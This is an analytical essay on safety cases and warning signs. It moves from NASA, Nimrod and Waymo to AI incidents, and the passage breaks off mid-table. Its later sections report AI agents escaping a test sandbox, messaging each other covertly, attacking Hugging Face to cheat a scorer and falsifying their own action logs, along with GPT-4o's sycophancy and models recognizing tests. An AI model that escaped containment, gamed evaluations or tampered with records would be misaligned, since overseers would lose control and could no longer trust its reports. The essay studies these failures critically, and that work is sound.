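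Haddon-Cave blamed a "general malaise", a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That belief affected how hard people looked for hazards. If someone had written it into the safety case as a premise, a reviewer could easily have undercut it. Risktec reports that design changes in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the 2006 accident, so the early part of the safety record came from aircraft with a different design.

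NASA's engineers had measured and debated the O-ring erosion, but the Nimrod failure is closer to Barry Turner's incubation period, in which nobody grasps what the warning signs mean. The formal safety case may have made this worse. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes a false sense of security and resources diverted from real safety work.

Haddon-Cave still thought that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the accident (reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). He called the missed risks obvious in a later speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*. A fire analysis is meant to find hazards like a hot duct close to fuel, although hindsight may have made this one look plainer than it was.

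### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identifies. She worries that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on an e-mail list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarizes another criticism, that regulators who read a safety case adopt the presenters' mindset when they should act as adversaries.

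The Nimrod accident is often cited in this debate. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave's findings support a narrower conclusion, since he blamed one very bad safety case and wanted a good one. A critic could still reply that a method is dangerous if busy people so easily reduce it to paperwork.

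Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, answered Rae by asking why engineers in civil aviation who approve designs on the regulator's behalf did not suffer from the same bias "in spades". The 737 MAX crashes, which happened after he wrote, make his example look weaker. They also partly support his case, because they show that the bias evidently can occur without a safety case. Boeing and the FAA held on to a convenient assumption about pilots under the certification system that Ladkin was contrasting with safety cases. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports no systematic difference between assessors who work with safety cases and those in civil aviation, but this is one engineer's impression.

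Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against several criticisms that they say rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have shown that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

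The main reply to Leveson is that engineers can deliberately search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to do this at every step because outside reviewers, though a good defense against confirmation bias, usually arrive late. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who shows that a new light works by checking the bulb, the switch and the wiring. A reviewer objects that each could work today and fail next week. The electrician has shown only that the light works now, and has to add an argument about how long the parts will last.

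The software company BlackBerry QNX asks its engineers to argue that their system is unsafe. According to the company's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, this makes confirmation bias useful, because engineers trying to prove a system dangerous will look for flaws.

The idea is clever, but the evidence for it comes mostly from people who developed or use the method. The same engineers can also show this bias later, when they decide whether they have refuted their own doubts. A team under pressure to release a product has as much reason to accept a weak refutation as a weak claim, so it would help to have someone else decide. A fair trial would give two groups the designs of systems with known hidden faults, ask one to write ordinary safety cases and the other to search for defeaters, and count the faults each group found.

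### Safety performance indicators

Bloomfield and colleagues treat defeaters as active mainly while people are developing or assessing a safety case. Once the system is in use, someone has to notice that field evidence contradicts the argument and then reopen the argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, links field evidence to the argument in advance through *safety performance indicators*.

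*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each safety performance indicator combines a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its cars leave cyclists enough room, and set a threshold of one pass closer than 1.5 meters per 10,000 kilometers. If the cars record three over that distance, the measurement counts against the claim. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post on the standard, says that in such a case the associated claim "has been falsified".

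Companies already collect many measurements. NASA had precise figures for O-ring erosion, but a bad figure did not automatically call any safety claim into question. An indicator for the claim that no hot gas reaches the rings, with a threshold of zero, would have failed on the shuttle's second flight in 1981. Manufacturers can also use indicators to check assumptions. If Boeing had attached one to its assumption that pilots respond to MCAS within four seconds, the 10-second response in the simulator in 2012 would have exceeded the threshold.

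A determined organization can still raise the threshold, but it would have to do so in the safety case, beside the claim, where a reviewer could see the old number. Foam is a harder problem, because NASA would have breached a threshold of zero on every flight, and people soon learn to ignore a constant alarm. Indicators also cover only what someone thought to measure, and for very rare disasters they have to track precursors, such as close passes or eroded seals.

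The developer of the folder-tidying agent could have set a threshold of zero unapproved deletions. The three deletions would then have falsified the claim immediately, and the manager would have had to propose a new threshold to call them rare enough. But the developer would also have needed to know how many users lost a file without reporting it.

### Keeping AI safety cases current

AI developers replace their systems much faster than aircraft makers do, so an argument about one model may be out of date within months. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automated test-grader that engineers checked against the previous version of a product. If the requirements have since changed even a little, the old check provides no evidence about how well the grader handles the changed requirements. Similarly, thousands of clean tests on last month's model may not cover what is new in this month's.

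Engineers keep revising a *dynamic* safety case as the system changes and field evidence arrives. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to *frontier* AI, the most advanced models. Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case is incomplete until developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as residual doubt. The paper recommends a way to investigate threats discovered after a model's release, starting with the most significant.

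A product with millions of users will generate more odd reports than anyone can investigate, so developers have to rank them. But they have to rank a report before they know what caused it, so a serious problem that looks minor gets a low priority. For example, NASA ranked the STS-112 foam strike by the dent it made in the booster ring. Developers can reduce this risk by raising the priority of a minor report whenever similar ones arrive.

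On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that developers would submit a structured safety case before training begins, and that several senior managers would review it, each with the power to veto the run. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

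Several of the proposals concern counter-evidence. Developers would keep unalterable records of what AI agents did, which protects the evidence from an undermining defeater. They would also track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, with thresholds that could block further work. This addresses an undercutting defeater, because a model may behave well only because it has recognized the test. The result would then be accurate but reveal little about its behavior elsewhere.

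The training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. This is a sensible default because the run could no longer continue simply because nobody responded. But someone can acknowledge an alert without answering it. In the cycle that Diane Vaughan found at NASA, officials acknowledged the danger every time and then accepted it. The rule would be much more useful if the person on call also had to state what caused the alert and what evidence would disprove that explanation.

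The guidelines cover training but not the use of models inside and outside the company, where field evidence in the strict sense appears. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was unsure whether the proposals would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

By November 18, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company had revised one of its safety arguments after July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on *sandboxing* (isolating a model from other computers) alone to contain its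 models. It cut its research clusters off from the internet and extended its monitoring.

OpenAI now also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new system. A successful escape would count against the claim of containment before anyone outside was harmed. Failed attempts are weaker evidence about the next model, which may be better at escaping.

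## Public AI products: how developers answered reports of unexpected behavior

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and within days users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Microsoft blamed very long chats and soon limited each one to five questions. A user had complained on the company's support forum in November 2022 that a test version was rude, but Microsoft has not said whether anyone responsible for the launch read the complaint. If nobody did, the case is closer to Barry Turner's unnoticed warnings than to normalization of deviance, which requires an official review.

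OpenAI has published much more about an update to ChatGPT that went wrong in April 2025, including what its testers noticed before the release.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

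OpenAI had approved the update after several kinds of checks. It ran *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test questions, and safety tests that mostly covered malicious users. Experts on its staff also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, in an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

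The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions, but released it, mainly because users had responded well.

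The A/B test could not show whether the testers were right to worry. It counted thumbs-up ratings, so a model would likely do well whether it had become more helpful or had learned to flatter people. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

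Roger Boisjoly lost a similar argument before Challenger's last launch, when he had photographs and his own judgment but no figures. But he could say which part might fail and why, so his warning was much more specific than that of OpenAI's testers, who could say only that something was wrong.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' judgment. A writer at Interconnects, an AI newsletter, was more sympathetic and noted that odd models are common in development and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. Who is right depends partly on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published. If such false alarms occur with every third update, overruling the testers was a reasonable risk, although it turned out badly.

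OpenAI made a clearer mistake earlier, one that can be seen without hindsight. Its written principles for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Without an acceptance criterion for this requirement, good scores could not show that the model met it.

OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

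OpenAI's explanation changed during the following week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Someone who read only that account would conclude that OpenAI needed better training data. In the second account, on May 2, OpenAI described the testers' doubts and called the launch "the wrong call". That explanation is more useful because it identifies a decision the company could make differently next time.

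OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It had used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to stop a release. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

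OpenAI's response involved discounting but not normalization, because the company gave a warning too little weight once, then reversed its decision within four days and tightened its standard. The reversal is weaker evidence about OpenAI than it would be about NASA, because restoring an old version of a program takes a day, while redesigning the shuttle's booster joint took 32 months. The problem was also obvious soon after the release. OpenAI's new rules would face a harder test if a model did harm slowly, in ways that users enjoyed.

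### Forecasting misbehavior before a release

One way to give reviewers something firmer than impressions is to estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use. In 2026 a team at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method for doing this:

1. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
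2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. The researchers run an automated search for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and use another model to check each reply for known kinds.
4. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

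The correlation was easy to achieve because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times more common than others, so anyone who knew the previous model's rates could get the order roughly right. The researchers' forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would not change. The method was more useful for large changes. It beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

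The table compares two good forecasts with the five worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
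| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers expected this to become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so their forecast was off by a factor of 21. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, and say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main difference. A forecast for a later model would show whether the fix worked.

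Only five forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. One of the five concerned emotional reliance, which is close to GPT-4o's problem of sycophancy. The 20 categories don't include sycophancy itself, although OpenAI may test for it separately.

Williams and colleagues disclosed weaknesses in their own work. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them after it, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later found and corrected a copying error that had made their method look better than it was.

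The method also makes safety tests harder for models to recognize. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the material from each group of traditional tests. It labeled only 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabeled.

The method is unlikely to catch very rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. The sample also left out conversations with attached files and conversations from business customers, and it could not include new uses people would find for a more capable model.

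An accurate forecast does not make the behavior acceptable. The researchers correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as the model before it, but they set no limit on what rate would be acceptable. If reviewers compare each model only with the last one, a rate of 220 for the next model would look like a small change from 207, although it is more than triple the earlier rate of 65. NASA's reviewers similarly judged new O-ring damage against old damage. The forecasts would protect better against such drift if OpenAI also published the highest rate it would accept before it knew the results.

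### Waymo and school buses

A driverless car's mistakes around school buses are easier to count than a chatbot's lapses, because a bus's stop arm is either out or not, and cameras on the buses record the cars that pass it. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do.

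In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes wrongly classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road.

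Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a news report about a car that had driven around a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The agency thought there had probably been other cases, given how far Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and on October 30 a safety committee ordered a repair outside the normal release schedule.

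Waymo initially responded well. It noticed the anomaly, explained it and had a repair ready in about six weeks. But the violations continued in Austin, where the school district counted them.

| Date | Stage of the repair | Violations in Austin since August |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2025 | Waymo starts installing it | 14 |
| November 20, 2025 | Three days after the last car received it | 19 |
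| December 1, 2025 | Two weeks after the last car received it | 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | A month after the formal recall | 24 |

In a letter from Austin ISD (2025), the district's lawyers complained that five of the first 19 violations had happened after Waymo assured them on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, but the later violations are harder to explain that way. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported the 20th violation, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a total of 24.

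Waymo's explanation also covered only some of the violations. Waymo told NHTSA that it had linked 12 citations to the defect, the last on November 14. That leaves at least eight of Austin's first 20 violations without a public explanation.

An incident on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped correctly, but Waymo's repair could not prevent the assistant's mistake. Thiokol's engineers had similarly fixed one cause of O-ring damage, only for another to appear.

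### The comparison with human drivers

In November the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. An official at NHTSA, Topka (2025), then asked the company whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. On December 2 Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, including figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Three days later *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo would not suspend its service near schools, because it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations.

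The comparison is relevant because, if the taxis disappeared, many of their passengers would travel in cars driven by people, who also break this law. On January 12, five human drivers passed the same bus that the Waymo car passed. A city that wants fewer children hurt should care whether human drivers or the taxis break the law more often.

But Waymo did not include either rate in its recall report, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The comparison also replaces a fixed requirement to stop and stay stopped with a standard that depends on how badly other people drive. A safety performance indicator based on the law would have had a threshold of zero. A software mistake also affects the whole fleet until the company fixes it, whereas one careless driver's ticket is little evidence of how the next person will drive.

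Waymo had already changed the software and went ahead with the recall, but it used the comparison to reject a temporary pause that would have cost it some business for a few hours on school days. New violations were still coming in, so the company had weak grounds for believing that the repair was complete.

### The federal inquiry in November 2026

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on November 6, 2026, into whether Waymo's repair of 2,895 vehicles was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the new software (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The inquiry is at an early stage, and NHTSA has not found that the repair failed.

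The repair may have worked better than the agency's statement suggests. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and many more months have passed since. Suppose that Waymo's cars passed 10 stopped buses a month before the repair and 3 a month afterward. Ten months later, 30 of the 50 incidents would have happened after the repair, even though it cut the monthly number by 70%. NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encountered stopped buses to judge how well the repair worked, and it asked Waymo for that number in December 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a blog about AI failures, notes that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

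Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, the improvement is real. Austin counted five violations in the eight weeks before mid-January, which included the winter holidays. At that rate, there would have been about 12 more in the roughly 20 school weeks since March, and the chance of none would be less than 1 in 100,000. But this is the company's own statement, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

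On this evidence, Waymo's handling of school buses partly fits normalization of deviance. Violations recurred after the company declared the problem solved, and it kept its cars on the road during school hours. But it never argued publicly that passing a stopped bus was acceptable, whereas NASA's engineers raised the limit for O-ring damage. Waymo also seems to have kept working on the problem until the citations stopped.

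### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo has since had a similar problem on freeways. In May 2026 it stopped offering freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a highway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic.

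California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The department said the latest incidents happened despite the corrective action Waymo took after those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other cities. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

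*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept, because Waymo itself had described more than a dozen such incursions in its June recall. Waymo also cites a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. If the figure is right, it is good evidence about driving in general but weak evidence about the risk to road workers, because construction zones make up a small part of the miles the cars drive.

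The freeway case comes closer to Vaughan's cycle than the other AI cases do. Waymo acknowledged a danger, reviewed it, officially judged it resolved, and put the cars back into service, where the problem returned. But Waymo had wrongly claimed to have fixed the incursions, which is different from accepting them as normal. An organization that keeps its standard and fails to meet it needs better engineering and stricter tests before it resumes service. Waymo would be normalizing deviance if it began to defend a certain number of incursions as tolerable because its cars crash less often than people do.

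## Incident reports on AI agents in 2026: warnings seen before the Hugging Face attack

An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 internally and had not released them to customers in that form. The attack is therefore field evidence about how OpenAI contained and monitored its experiments, rather than about a public product such as ChatGPT.

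The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To see the full extent of their abilities, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it builds into its products. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. OpenAI's safety judgment was that this isolation would hold. In the seven weeks before the attack, its staff saw evidence against that judgment three times.

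### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

The table is based on the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on August 26, 2026. The "message board" was a set of notes that agents left for one another on a shared software server.

| Date | What staff saw | Who saw it | How they classified it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board; forbidden internet access | An unnamed internal team | Not reported | Not reported |
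| June 27 | Suspicious network activity by agents that were using a message board | On-call responders, after an automated alert | Part of an ExploitGym test | Let the test continue |
| July 5–7 | Agents' takeover of the shared server, found after it crashed | Incident responders | A security incident | Rebuilt the server, closed known gaps and resumed testing |
| July 11–13 | No sign of the attack on Hugging Face, as far as OpenAI has reported | Nobody | – | – |
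| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had broken in | OpenAI staff | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Asked Hugging Face about that data |
| July 19 | Unusual use of internal accounts | Responders, after an automated alert | Unexpected model behavior, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert |
| July 20 | Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | Responders | Probably the same incident | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym |
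| July 21 | – | – | – | Announced OpenAI's involvement |

The decision of June 27 is the hardest to understand. The test did not call for agents to exchange messages, so the messages that responders found were evidence that the isolation had failed, whatever the agents were using them for. OpenAI has said only that on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required", without giving their reasons. They may have thought that suspicious network activity was normal in a hacking test, which is sensible but does not account for messages between agents.

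Eight days later, the leaders who handled the server crash did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. Staff removed exposed credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and reported a flaw to the server software's developer. They also erased the message board, but only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

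The July 19 alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. By then Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their records, so they would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data and learned three days later that its own agents were responsible.

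### Whether an earlier response would have helped

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote "should have" instead, conceding that its response was wrong and not only that another was possible. It also acknowledged weaknesses in how it had escalated early warnings.

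The decision of June 27 can be criticized without hindsight. OpenAI had designed the sandbox to isolate the agents, and responders knew that day that agents were communicating. A reviewer could have asked how they were communicating and for how long.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes a stronger claim in its headline than OpenAI did. Stopping one test on June 27 would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agents responsible belonged to tests that began in July. OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the server on July 5 and 6, but the new agents still got out within about two days. An earlier response would have helped mainly if someone had asked why agents kept finding ways to communicate and had kept the tests closed until they had an answer.

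OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and OpenAI had not been running it on these tests. The claim is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the system's detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so its success on that incident is only weak evidence that it would catch a future one.

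### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells with stronger safeguards.

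Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because some of the programs in ExploitGym have no flaw that can be exploited as required. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. OpenAI's figures also suggest that the impossible tasks contributed. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

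This is a better explanation than NASA had for its foam losses, because OpenAI can test it by removing the impossible tasks and seeing whether the behavior stops. But it doesn't explain why the isolation failed or why people who noticed the failure let the work continue.

The investigators also found that at least 20% of the agents they studied had shown interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, all apparently in small experiments. The falsification was aimed at the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign of attempts to fool people. The finding still matters for any safety case that relies on such records because the agents, unlike Challenger's O-rings, could alter the evidence used to judge their safety.

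OpenAI gave the investigators a good deal of access. They spent six days at its offices, received about 1,300 records with the agents' full reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. The limits on the investigation were also substantial:

- It covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all of the records dated from July 7 or later.
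- The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
- The records were so long that AI agents did most of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

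The investigators warned that their AI assistants had made mistakes and might have described the attackers too charitably. They also admitted they had worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders, but they stood by their conclusions.

The investigators' scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, which is the most important limit for understanding how OpenAI treated its warnings. The period they covered included June 27 and July 5 but not the late-May observation. Their questions were about what the agents did, and they did not examine any of the three decisions. The only published account of how staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI.

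### Incidents that came to light later

After the attack, OpenAI used its models to search records of millions of earlier training and test runs. It found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as agents sharing data with one another, had risen sharply during a training run that contributed to the main model. The earliest known sign was a file that an agent left on the shared server on April 20, five weeks before the internal team noticed anything.

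The technical report also describes agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI found no connection between the two events. Still, an analyst looking for accident precursors would have wanted to know in May that agents being tested were making changes on an outside company's website.

Leaving an anomaly uncorrected during training can also make the next one more likely. Ignoring a damaged O-ring did not make NASA's next O-ring worse, but a model in training learns from whatever earns it a reward. OpenAI found cases in which agents earned rewards after getting around the limits of their task. The agents that set up the new message board in July came from a model that had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI thinks such training made the behavior more likely, though it has not shown how much of the July attack this accounts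 for.

Anthropic and Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that their models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's cases involved three organizations and went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article from October, reports more than 100 incidents across the industry.

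California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public by then. Most were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that agents allegedly gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

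If the count is roughly right, it undermines part of OpenAI's explanation. In the technical report, the company called the attack "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The attack may well have been rare in its scale, but an organization that has lost control of its agents 80 times should not repeat NASA's mistake with foam by treating loss of control as a rare event.

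### Normalization or poor triage?

One interpretation is that OpenAI's staff had come to regard such behavior as normal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, expressed a version of this view when he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The June 27 decision resembles Diane Vaughan's cycle because responders investigated a warning and then let the test continue.

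However, that was one pass through the cycle, and normalization requires the decision to become a precedent. Nobody has shown that staff later cited the decision or that OpenAI had loosened a written limit. When responders found the damaged server on July 5, they declared a security incident and took it offline. They would have been less likely to do so if they had regarded the agents' behavior as normal.

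The other interpretation is that OpenAI sorted and escalated its warnings badly, as organizations under pressure often do. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026), written for security professionals, summarizes this view in its title. The late-May team had the earliest evidence, the on-call staff knew about the message board, and the leaders with the authority to keep testing closed apparently knew about neither. Vaughan would call this structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone accepting a deviation.

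Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was astonished by the late-May observation. "Not noticing is one thing," he wrote, but he thought seeing agents message each other or reach the internet was quite another. His reaction is understandable, because forbidden internet access plainly breaches a requirement and needs no expert interpretation. But OpenAI has not said whether the team reported what it saw, and the team was not at fault if it raised an alarm that nobody answered.

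The number of missed chances suggests a common cause. If each of the three groups had an independent one-in-three chance of missing the significance of what it saw, all three would have missed it only about 4% of the time. A shared belief that such behavior was harmless would explain the pattern, but so would the lack of a rule about whom to tell. The calculation also overstates the coincidence, because people searched for these missed chances only after an attack had occurred.

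California's lawyers have not settled on one interpretation either. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI ignored a sign only if someone there saw it and set it aside. The following records could show whether anyone did.

| Record | If the behavior had become normal | If triage failed |
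|---|---|---|
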